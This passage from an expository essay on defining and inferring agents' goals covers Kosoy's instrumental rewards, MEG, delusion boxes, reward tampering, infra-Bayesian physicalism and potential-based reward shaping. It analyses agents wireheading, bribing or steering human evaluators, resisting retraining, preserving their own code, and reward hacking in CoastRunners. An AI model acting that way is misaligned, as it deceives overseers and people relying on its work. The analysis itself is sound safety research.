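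Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. One simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and mechanically follows $\pi$. Another is that the person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, where the reward is $R_\pi$. Both take only slightly more space to write down than $\pi$. No explanation can be much shorter than $\pi$, because applying its planner to its reward produces $\pi$. These useless explanations are therefore among the simplest.

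Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length of the description. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who pursues a goal sensibly from someone who wants the opposite and always acts against that desire.

The explanation we would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with qualitative arguments rather than a proof, and their results on length assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, and cannot get these assumptions from observation. People seem to share such assumptions,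 since they often agree about one another's motives.

### Simple goals that few policies achieve

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* answers by changing what counts as a good explanation. A convincing goal should be simple to state, but only a complicated policy should be able to achieve it as well as the agent does. If the agent's prior beliefs are known, the score is

$$g_0(\pi)=\sup_U\Big(\min_{\pi':\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U)\Big).$$

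Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, and $U$ ranges over computable utility functions that give each infinite history a score from 0 to 1. The first term is the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as $\pi$ according to $U$, and the second is the length of $U$. The best candidates for the agent's goal are the utility functions for which the first term minus the second is close to its maximum.

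Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\pi$ takes 10,000 bits to describe and the agent's goal takes 500, and that no policy shorter than 8,000 bits achieves the goal as well. Ignoring small constants, four possible explanations score as follows:

| Proposed utility function | Shortest policy that does as well | Length of the function | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays for following $\pi$ | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
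| The goal reversed | 0 | 500 | −500 |
| The goal | 8,000 | 500 | 7,500 |

These utility functions may depend on the agent's actions, so the score excludes $R_\pi$ without restricting them to instrumental states. The twitching robot gets a low score because a very short program can produce its whole policy.

The full version, the algorithmic descriptive agency measure (ADAM), also searches over the agent's possible beliefs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* interprets it as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. One variant replaces the length of the shortest adequate policy with the rarity of adequate policies. If a randomly drawn policy has a one-in-a-million chance of doing as well, this term is about 20 bits. It is an open problem whether the two versions always agree to within a constant.

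The agenda presents this approach as an argument against Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, but the two disagree less than it seems. An observer using the score credits agents only with goals they achieve well, and so would mistake a person who always acts against their own goal for a sensible person with the opposite goal. It is reasonable to assume that people don't always act against their own goals, but this is still an assumption about their rationality, which Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer would need.

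Even for an ideal agent, the inferred goal may not be unique. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, the functions must agree locally, up to a change of scale and starting point. A reader asked about a Go-playing AI whose winning strategy might not change if some strange position were worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated is false, because setting the utility to zero after an action the agent never takes leaves its policy optimal. Other versions might still be true.

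Another reader pointed out that a very powerful agent might get a low score. Its program could consist of a general search procedure, a goal and a number that determines how long to search. Even a very large number can have a short description, so the program might be barely longer than the description of its goal. Kosoy agreed that this was important and expects the present measure to be only a toy model. A more realistic measure would count computing time as well as program length.

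### Measuring goal-directedness

According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, "goal" does not yet have a precise definition. Until it does, researchers can measure an AI system's time horizon, the highest task difficulty at which it still succeeds about half the time. This tracks agency through performance but does not identify what the system is trying to achieve.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead ask how well a proposed goal predicts an agent's actions. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

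$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

The sum covers the agent's decisions $D$. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information on which a decision depends, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. For each achievable expected utility, the set $\Pi_U$ contains the most random policy that achieves it, so the set covers every level of competence from the lowest to the highest. MEG takes the policy in $\Pi_U$ that best predicts the agent and measures how much better its predictions are than random guessing.

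Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, for an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make its score negative.

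MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG is zero for any utility function the agent cannot influence, so the twitching robot scores zero for any goal concerning the lamp in its room. A constant utility function also gives zero, because it predicts the agent's actions no better than random choice does. But if the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score. They avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the states of an MDP, much as Kosoy leaves past actions out of instrumental rewards. For the same reason, they do not think measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would be very informative.

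One test of the measure used a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent tries to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As the agent's actions were made more random, its score fell toward zero. The score for the true goal also fell when the goal was enlarged from one square to as many as four, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when a neural network was used to find the utility function that best predicted the agent's behavior. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares explained its behavior better than its true, broader goal.

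Behavior can also make a means look like an end. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate variables, it appears at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the outcome. For example, if an aid worker can reduce malaria only by hanging mosquito nets, her actions are at least as strong evidence that she wants to hang nets as that she wants to reduce malaria.

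Computing MEG requires running different policies in the agent's environment, which may be infeasible if the environment is large. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ in one choice at the start that takes them to different places.

More recent tests of language models have compared their actions with the best actions for a known goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) did this for agents navigating grids. The share of optimal moves fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps, beyond which the estimates were noisier. The agents also departed further from the optimal policy on grids that were larger or had more obstacles. These results alone do not establish that the agents were less committed to distant goals, because a fully committed agent that was bad at navigation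 could make the same mistakes.

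## Where the definition stops working

Under Kosoy's definition, the designer has to provide a reward function that covers every environment the agent could meet, and the agent has to keep acting and observing forever. But designers usually have one environment in mind, and real agents can lose their senses, break down, or work alongside agents with different senses.

### Extending a goal to every state

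A designer typically starts with one model of the world and assigns a reward to each of its hidden states. The map $I_T$ turns those states into instrumental states, and affinity fixes the reward of any mixture of them. All the other points in $IS_\omega$ still need a reward.

Suppose a designer has modeled only squares 2 and 4 of the robot's row and values them at 1 and 0. Looking one move ahead, with $x$ and $y$ as the chances of seeing the star after EAST and WEST, the two squares are at $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$. Many affine functions fit the designer's two numbers, including these three:

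| Reward function | Square 2 | Square 4 | Square 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25x-0.125$ | 1 | 0 | −0.125 |
| $1.125-1.25y$ | 1 | 0 | 1.125 |
| $0.5+0.625x-0.625y$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Depending on the function, square 1, at $(0,0)$, is worse than square 4, better than square 2, or halfway between them.

Kosoy suggests two ways to choose. One is to take the smallest extension, the function whose reward changes least from one state to another. A natural measure of this change is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards on the whole square of one-step states, but it is 1.25 for all three functions. Kosoy expects such ties to be common and suspects that the method may not achieve much. The third function is the smallest by ordinary Euclidean length, but the problem gives no particular reason to use that measure.

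The other suggestion is to take the simplest extension. By Theorem 1, every instrumental reward function has an experiment that measures it, so one can look for the shortest program that computes both the experiment's policy and its score. The experiment for the first function only has to move EAST and score 1.125 for the star and −0.125 otherwise, while the one for the second moves WEST and swaps the scores. These programs are about equally short, so choosing between them would be arbitrary. Kosoy also considers averaging over many extensions, giving simpler ones more weight. Weighting these two equally produces the third function. Kosoy leaves both suggestions for future research, and a short program may not be what the designer had in mind.

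An older method, from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), translates a goal from one model to another. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, in which case it can no longer evaluate its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

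The remedy is a map $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The reward of a new state is the average of the old rewards under that distribution. A second map, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes the other way. Good maps allow either model to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, for example, one can translate the state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. De Blanc looks for the maps that make the total error of such predictions as small as possible:

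$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. $T^x$ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and $A$ contains the probability of each observation in each state. $D$ is the sum over all states of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another.

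De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best maps from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new center cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The translated goal gives 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else, as it should.

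Kosoy doesn't know whether such a translation always produces an instrumental reward function, and sees no reason why it should. Suppose the new model contains a state that behaves exactly like a coin toss between two others. An affine reward must give that state the average of the other two rewards, but de Blanc's criterion doesn't require this. The problem doesn't arise in the corridor, because any rewards for its five cells fit some affine function. De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

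A designer can avoid having to extend the reward by specifying an experiment instead of a list of rewards, because an experiment already defines a reward on all of $IS_\omega$. But the experiment may not measure the right thing in worlds that nobody foresaw, including ones that the agent has rearranged.

### Sealed behind false observations

Suppose the aid program that earns reward for healthy villagers builds a machine that intercepts all of the program's observations. From then on, the machine responds to every action exactly as a malaria-free district would, and the program can never switch it off. By Proposition 3, the program is in the same instrumental state as one working in a district that really has no malaria, and every instrumental reward function must give both the same reward.

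This follows from the definition itself, so choosing a better reward function cannot prevent it. The no-traps assumption of Theorem 2 doesn't help either, because the program loses none of its own reward by sealing itself in.

If the program can open the seal, the two situations are different instrumental states, because some policy would reveal the sick villagers. A reward function can then distinguish them, but only if its experiment includes opening the seal. Suppose the paperclip maximizer Clippy tapes a picture of a paperclip to its window. If the experiment only opens the shutter and looks, the reward function will count the picture as a real paperclip. Wiping the window clean first prevents this error.

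The seal must also open fairly quickly. A continuous reward gives little weight to the distant future. Under the halving weights used earlier for the star, an agent would gain almost as much from a seal that takes 20 steps to open as from a permanent one. A designer can choose weights that fade more slowly, but for any fixed reward function, a temporary seal that lasts long enough is nearly as good as a permanent one.

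Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, introduced the standard version of this problem, the delusion box. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a small program $d$, which can rewrite the environment's observation before the agent receives it. They argue, without full proofs, that an ordinary reinforcement learner will use the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1. Suppose it believes that the box exists with probability $P$ and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $1-P(1-\bar r)$, so the agent will use the box once

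$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With $\bar r=0.5$, it needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau considered three other agents. One has a goal defined by its observations, and uses the box to produce those observations. Another tries to predict its observations correctly, and uses the box to make them predictable. Only the third, which seeks knowledge, avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

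Kosoy's definition can handle this particular box. The agent chooses $d$ again at every step, so it can always choose the program that leaves observations unchanged. A designer can therefore use an experiment that starts with that program. The reward then depends on what the agent would see with the box off, so the agent cannot raise it by turning the box on.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

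Another response is to reward the agent for what its model implies about the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives the example of dogs that are out of sight but that Hibbard believes are resting in the kitchen, because they are making no noise, and so counts as reasonably happy. Someone who cares about the dogs has a reason to avoid delusions, because delusions would make it harder to look after them.

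Hibbard's agent first finds the model $q$ that best explains its history $h$, taking into account how plausible each model was to begin with. It then calculates

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z),$$

where $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states and $u_q$ is the utility of that history. If the aid program worked like this, it would remember building its machine, and its model would still contain sick villagers. The program would have no reason to build even a permanent seal. Kosoy's semi-instrumental rewards can also achieve this, since they may depend on the agent's record of its own actions.

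Kosoy's Example 1 illustrates the drawback. Once a permanent seal is in place, no observation can correct the agent's beliefs about the outside, so it could be wrong about the villagers forever. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short summary of Hibbard's proposal, concedes that an agent with an inaccurate model can also fail in simpler ways, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

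Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples instead of a general proof. The proposal also needs a way to find the objects the goal refers to, such as dogs, in a model the agent has learned. The designer has to supply descriptions, such as text or images, that match something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent cannot pursue its goal.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) works out more exactly when belief-based rewards help. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can visit a certain tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to its camera. An ordinary reinforcement learner gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal.

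This trick can fail if the reward depends instead on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. The agent's view has room for four fakes, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The real diamonds affect what the agent may see later, so keeping track of them helps a model predict observations. But as Everitt and colleagues point out, representing progress on the task doesn't help such a model unless some possible future observation would reveal that progress. Kosoy's instrumental states have the same limit.

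Belief-based rewards have another weakness that instrumental states avoid. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as $(0.9, 0.1)$, while another might list the states in the opposite order. A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behavior when applied to the second. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent further training of its model. Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent judges all its plans by its current model, provided the reward function stays fixed and nothing outside the agent responds directly to the model. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may seek beliefs that the function misinterprets.

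Everitt and colleagues also consider rewards that depend on the agent's whole history. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then an agent rewarded only for following that policy can't gain anything by tampering. This is the reward $R_\pi$ again, and they acknowledge that it isn't useful in practice, since a designer who could write it down could usually just program the policy.

### When the experiment is a question

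Kosoy hoped that an agent might measure its reward by asking people. Suppose the aid program's experiment is to phone a village nurse and ask whether the children are well. The reward of a state is then the probability that the nurse would say yes. The program can raise that probability by preventing malaria, but it can also bribe the nurse or send her false test results, neither of which requires interfering with its own senses.

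The two villages, one healthy and one with a bribed nurse, are different instrumental states because a team could tell them apart by testing the children's blood. They receive the same reward only because the experiment ends with the telephone call. The fault is in the designer's choice of experiment. A better experiment might have the team show the nurse fresh test results before asking her, but it would take longer, which would increase the regret bound in Theorem 2.

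A different problem arises if the agent learns its goal from people's answers. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes an agent that deludes itself to satisfy a goal directly from one that shifts the evidence toward an easier goal. A utility function that depends only on the real state of the world removes the agent's incentive to delude itself. But an agent that is unsure which utility function is right might still steer the nurse into saying that she cares only about tidy records.

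Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to remove the incentive to steer. The agent can treat people's preferences as fixed and their answers only as evidence of those preferences, or it can work out what people would have told it if it had followed some known safe policy. Under the first approach, the designer has to specify how answers relate to preferences, because the agent never observes the preferences and so cannot learn the relation from data. Either kind of agent may still seek more information than people wish to give, for example by forcefully interrogating its user.

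### Rewards after death

Once an agent can give itself the maximum reward forever, it has little left to do except survive. Ring and Orseau examined a simplified case in which the agent's code can change into a program that always receives zero reward. They argue that the best reinforcement learner with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

Designers may want some machines to sacrifice themselves. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot whose main goal is to keep a certain person alive. If the only way to stop an assassin's bullets is to block them with its body, the robot should do so, even though it will never see whether the person escaped.

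Instrumental states describe an endless series of actions and observations, so it isn't obvious how they can represent death. One can add a special observation that the agent never receives before death and always receives afterward. The future then looks the same after every death, so all deaths correspond to one instrumental state with one fixed reward $d$.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 per step while it is guarding a living person, 0 per step if it survives the person's death, and $d$ per step once it is dead. With a discount factor of 0.9, being dead is worth $d/(1-0.9)=10d$. If $d$ is 0, the robot gains nothing by stepping in front of the bullets. If $d$ is 0.5, blocking them is worth 5, but walking off a roof while the assassin shoots the person is also worth 5. No value of $d$ makes the robot prefer a sacrifice that saves the person to one that doesn't. A semi-instrumental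 reward could depend on whether the robot stepped in front of the bullets, because that is in its record, but still not on whether the person survived.

Kosoy considers letting the agent continue as a "ghost", which keeps observing the real world after death but can no longer affect it. The person's survival would then affect the agent's future observations, so the reward could depend on it. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses might come to expect that it will become a ghost. If it has watched a room through a camera for years, the simplest prediction may be that the video will keep showing the room after the agent shuts down. The agent could never check this prediction, however, and Kosoy calls the idea very fragile and doubts that it would guarantee reasonable behavior.

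Death is also usually a trap, so Theorem 2 would not apply to the bodyguard even if its reward were well defined. One could give up on learning guarantees and ask only that the agent choose the best policy given its prior beliefs. There would then be no reason to exclude unobservable rewards, and the model could contain many dead states that look the same but have different rewards. The bodyguard could sacrifice itself exactly when it believed this would help. But there would be no guarantee about how the agent performs in any particular environment, and finding the best policy would take an impractical amount of computation.

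Kosoy prefers to use delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand a decision to an advisor. The agent learns to avoid every trap the advisor knows about, and in the long run it does as well as anyone could with the advisor's beliefs, even if the advisor could not find such a policy alone. Kosoy would allow any rewards for dead states but require the rewards for living states to depend only on the instrumental state. The agent would also need an experiment that it knows is safe to run. Kosoy thinks a regret bound for this combination is plausible but has not proved one.

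An agent of this kind would also help shut itself down if it consulted the advisor and the advisor acted to shut it down. The same would apply to any other agents it built, because building one may be irreversible and so would need the advisor's approval. Kosoy speculates that people who die for others may be following similar advice from their society about what happens after they are gone. On this account, self-sacrifice makes sense for an individual but not for humanity as a whole, since no one would be left to give the advice.

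### Two agents with the same goal

Suppose a doctor and an aid program both want fewer people to have malaria. The doctor sees patients and the program receives test results, so their instrumental reward functions are defined on different spaces, and whether the two are equal is not a well-defined question.

One reply is to put both agents into a single model with hidden states, so that we can compare the numbers their reward functions give to each state. But the comparison then depends on the model, and Kosoy introduced instrumental states so that goals would not depend on a model. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that translating between different agents would require a joint prior over their observations, and that there is no natural one.

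Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a more radical solution in 2021, called infra-Bayesian physicalism. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent represents its uncertainty as a set of probability distributions and judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set. "Physicalism" means that the agent's hypotheses describe the whole universe, with the agent as one part of it.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy gave another reason to want such hypotheses. If someone throws a towel over an agent's camera, every pixel turns black. An agent that describes the world through its own observations can easily entertain the idea that the laws of physics change whenever this happens, because "every pixel is black" is a very short description. The same event is extremely complicated to describe in terms of particles and fields, so a physicalist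 agent would consider the idea absurd.

### Goals about which programs run

A physicalist agent's goal depends on which computations the universe runs and what their results are. Let $\Gamma$ be a set of possible assignments of results to programs. In one member of $\Gamma$, $7\times9$ is 63, and in another it is 16. A subset $\alpha$ of $\Gamma$ contains the assignments that are consistent with everything that physically happens. The agent tries to minimize a loss function

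$$L(\gamma,\alpha),\qquad \gamma\in\alpha\subseteq\Gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ gives the true results.

If every assignment in $\alpha$ gives 63 for $7\times9$, the universe has run that calculation. Perhaps someone entered it into a calculator, or arranged 63 chairs in a grid of 7 by 9. If the assignments in $\alpha$ disagree about the answer, nothing physical depends on it, and the universe has not run the calculation. Kosoy told Filan that the test is whether the physical world would look different if the program had a different result. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform applies this test by converting the agent's joint beliefs about physics and programs into beliefs about which programs are running.

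On this view a person is also a computation, so an agent can care about someone it never observes. A physicalist bodyguard could care whether the universe keeps running the person's computation after it stops running the robot's. The set of programs doesn't depend on anyone's senses, so all physicalist agents can define their goals on the same space. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025), this makes it trivial to define what it means for two agents to have the same goal: they have the same loss function.

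In exchange, the agent must treat a simulation of something as equal to the thing itself. A physicalist paperclip maximizer's goal is for the universe to run computations of a physical world full of paperclips, so metal paperclips and simulated ones satisfy it equally. Kosoy acknowledged in the interview with Filan that people may find this objectionable, but suggested they may also find it liberating, since they need not worry about whether they live in a simulation.

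The original version had a stranger consequence, the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can prefer that more programs run but never that fewer do. This comes from combining the bridge transform with worst-case reasoning. Any description of the universe might leave out a finer level of detail where more programs are running, so under the original transform the agent can never be sure that a program is not running.

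Suppose a program represents a person suffering from malaria, and the agent's loss is 5 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. Curing the person should reduce the loss, but the worst-case loss stays at 5 because the agent cannot rule out that the same program is running elsewhere in the universe. A preference for a program to run does not have this problem, because the agent can be sure that a program is running.

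The aid program's goal could therefore include healthy lives but not the prevention of illness. Simulating a healthy village in enough detail would achieve that goal as fully as curing a real one, and the real villagers' illness could not count against the program. A delusion box with good enough simulations inside would no longer be a delusion by the agent's standard. Kosoy called the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework.

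*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The original transform accepts every account of which programs are running that fits the agent's beliefs, including accounts in which all of them are. The new version, called conservative, starts from the accounts in which as little is running as those beliefs allow. An agent can now conclude that a program is not running, so it can have a reason to prevent suffering. The new version still does not distinguish a person from a simulation of that person.

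Under the conservative transform, more information can introduce a possibility that the agent had ruled out, and the original transform sensibly prevents this. Suppose there is a single program whose result is either 1 or 2, and the agent knows nothing about how that result relates to the physical world. The original transform leaves open whether the program is running, while the conservative one implies that it is not. If the agent then becomes certain that the result is 1, the conservative transform implies that the program is running, because in this theory no one can know a result that the universe has not computed.

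Neither version has a counterpart to Theorem 2. In 2022 Kosoy could describe only very simple guarantees, such as that an agent should do as well as one that knew from the start which universe it was in, if it can find this out by an experiment at no loss. According to the April 2025 post, the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory, and researchers still need to define regret for physicalist agents in a way that makes learning possible and then prove bounds on it.

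## Paying an agent for progress

A designer who can state a goal exactly may still reward an agent for steps that help reach it, because an agent rewarded only at the goal can learn very slowly. This practice is called reward shaping. It can go badly wrong, but one form of it provably leaves the agent's best policy unchanged.

### Why a distant reward teaches slowly

Suppose a robot must pass through 20 rooms, each with two doors. In each room, one door leads onward and the other leads back to the start. The only reward is at the end. A robot that chooses at random succeeds on about one attempt in a million. Until it first succeeds, every attempt earns zero, so its rewards give it no reason to prefer one door to another.

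Even a success teaches the robot little at first. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate $V$ of each state's value and adjusts it after every move in proportion to the error

$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s$ is the state it left and $s'$ is the state it reached. The first success raises only the estimate for the last room. A later run that reaches that room can raise the estimate for the room before it, and so on, at most one room further back per run.

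The robot could also get a small bonus for each correct door. If it remembers which doors gave a bonus, it will guess wrong about ten times in all before it knows the whole route.

### The bicycle and the boat

In Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), an agent had to learn to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal and did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. On half of each circle it earned reward for getting closer to the goal, and on the other half it lost nothing. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 meters earns reward for about 60 meters of progress, and the agent can repeat the lap indefinitely.

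A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and moving from the last position to the goal gives 100. An agent that goes straight from the first position to the goal gets a total of 97. A bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions raises this total to 106. But the agent can also step forward for 2 and back for −1, gaining 1 per loop. Without discounting, it can get more than 106 by repeating this loop and never reaching the goal.

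OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known later case, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way around the track, the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

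DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. This is right about the mechanism, but OpenAI had not added the targets to a reward for finishing. The targets made up the game's own score, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent was therefore rewarded for hitting targets, with no separate reward for the goal they were meant to serve.

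### A bonus the agent has to give back

The bicycle agent's reward function needed a penalty for moving away from the goal equal to the bonus for moving closer. Suppose an agent repeatedly takes one step toward the goal and one step back. If it gets a bonus of 1 for each step forward and no penalty for stepping back, it collects 100 over a hundred loops. Subtracting 1 for each step back brings the total to zero, however many loops it completes.

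Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

According to the theorem, the same policies are optimal with and without the added reward. A potential works like height on a hill. A walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height, whatever the route.

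To prove this, add up the discounted bonuses over the first $n$ moves:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes. Each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, with the same discount factor, so the two terms cancel. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the agent started, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

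The discount factor inside $F$ is easy to overlook. With $\gamma=0.9$ and potentials of 0 and 1, the step forward gives a reward of $0.9$ and the step back gives $-1$. The $-1$ comes one step later, so it is discounted to $-0.9$, and the rewards around the loop again add up to zero.

When a run ends, the last term of the sum no longer shrinks toward zero, so the agent may gain by stopping at an ending where the potential is high. Setting the potential to zero at every ending removes the problem.

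In Klassen's row of positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give the same bonus of 3 for each move forward but subtract 3 for each move back. Stepping forward now earns 2 and stepping back earns −4, so each loop loses 2, the same as it would without shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. A designer who knows the environment may still be able to use such a bonus safely. For example, a plain bonus for approaching the goal would do no harm on a track where the bicycle could not turn around.

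### The best potential is the value function

Potentials help most when they resemble the value function. In the example of the robot on four squares, square 1 has a value of 0.87 and square 2 has a value of 0.98, and both moves from square 1 have an immediate reward of 0. If the potential equals the value, moving EAST from square 1 has an expected shaped reward of 0, while moving WEST has −0.08. A robot that looks only at its next reward will then choose EAST, the better move. In general, this potential gives the best action in every state an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action a negative one.

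This shaping reward is based entirely on means, but it is harmless because it is positive when the agent moves to a more valuable state and negative when it moves to a less valuable one. A proxy reward for being in a valuable state is instead given again on every step the agent stays there. Marklund and colleagues give a three-state example in which slightly conflating means with ends is enough to ruin the outcome, so they reject the idea that conflation merely gives the agent a helpfully shaped reward.

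By the theorem, the same policies are optimal for $R$ and $R+F$ whatever the potential, which also makes it harder to infer a goal from behavior.

In practice, designers have to guess the potential, because a designer who knew the value function would not need to train anything. Ng and colleagues tested guesses on a square grid where every step gave a reward of -1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. They reasoned that each attempt to approach the goal would make about 0.8 squares of progress, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another task, the agent had to collect four flags in order and then go to the goal, and the potential depended on how many of these five subgoals remained.

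Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such a potential makes the same updates as one that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. Shaping of this kind therefore changes the learner's starting point, and a bad potential gives it a bad start. The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit also depends on the agent's initial estimates and the size of the external rewards.

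### Rewards suited to a limited agent

The best reward to give an agent can differ from the reward by which we judge it, because the agent may be unable to find the optimal policy. A robot that can look only one move ahead does better on square 1 if it is rewarded for reaching square 2, while a robot that plans the whole route doesn't need that reward.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto developed this idea in 2009 in an evolutionary setting. According to the summary in *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025), they consider a reward function good if it leads to high expected fitness over the range of environments the agent may face. Which reward functions are good therefore depends on what those environments have in common and on the learner's properties. An animal rewarded only for having descendants would get almost no feedback during its life, whereas an animal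 rewarded for eating sweet food gets feedback at every meal. The sweet-food reward serves the animal well as long as sweet food is usually nourishing.

On this account, sweetness is a means from the standpoint of evolution, but the animal's own learning treats it as reward. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that we should not identify the reward signal with the animal's goal. If people's goal were the innate signal, science and love would be mere means to it, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produced it. If reward were instead the achievement of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, we would need to explain how people learned those goals without already having something to aim at.

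De Font-Reaulx proposes that the reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, called basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and increase. Similarly, the image on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. A person who knows that a button produces the signal can discount it, as they would an optical illusion. Other information can also change the estimate. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even before taking a bite.

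Temporal-difference learning still works under this proposal if the signal equals basic value on average at each step, at least in problems small enough for the agent to keep a separate estimate for every state. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. The agent could then remain wrong no matter how much evidence it collected.

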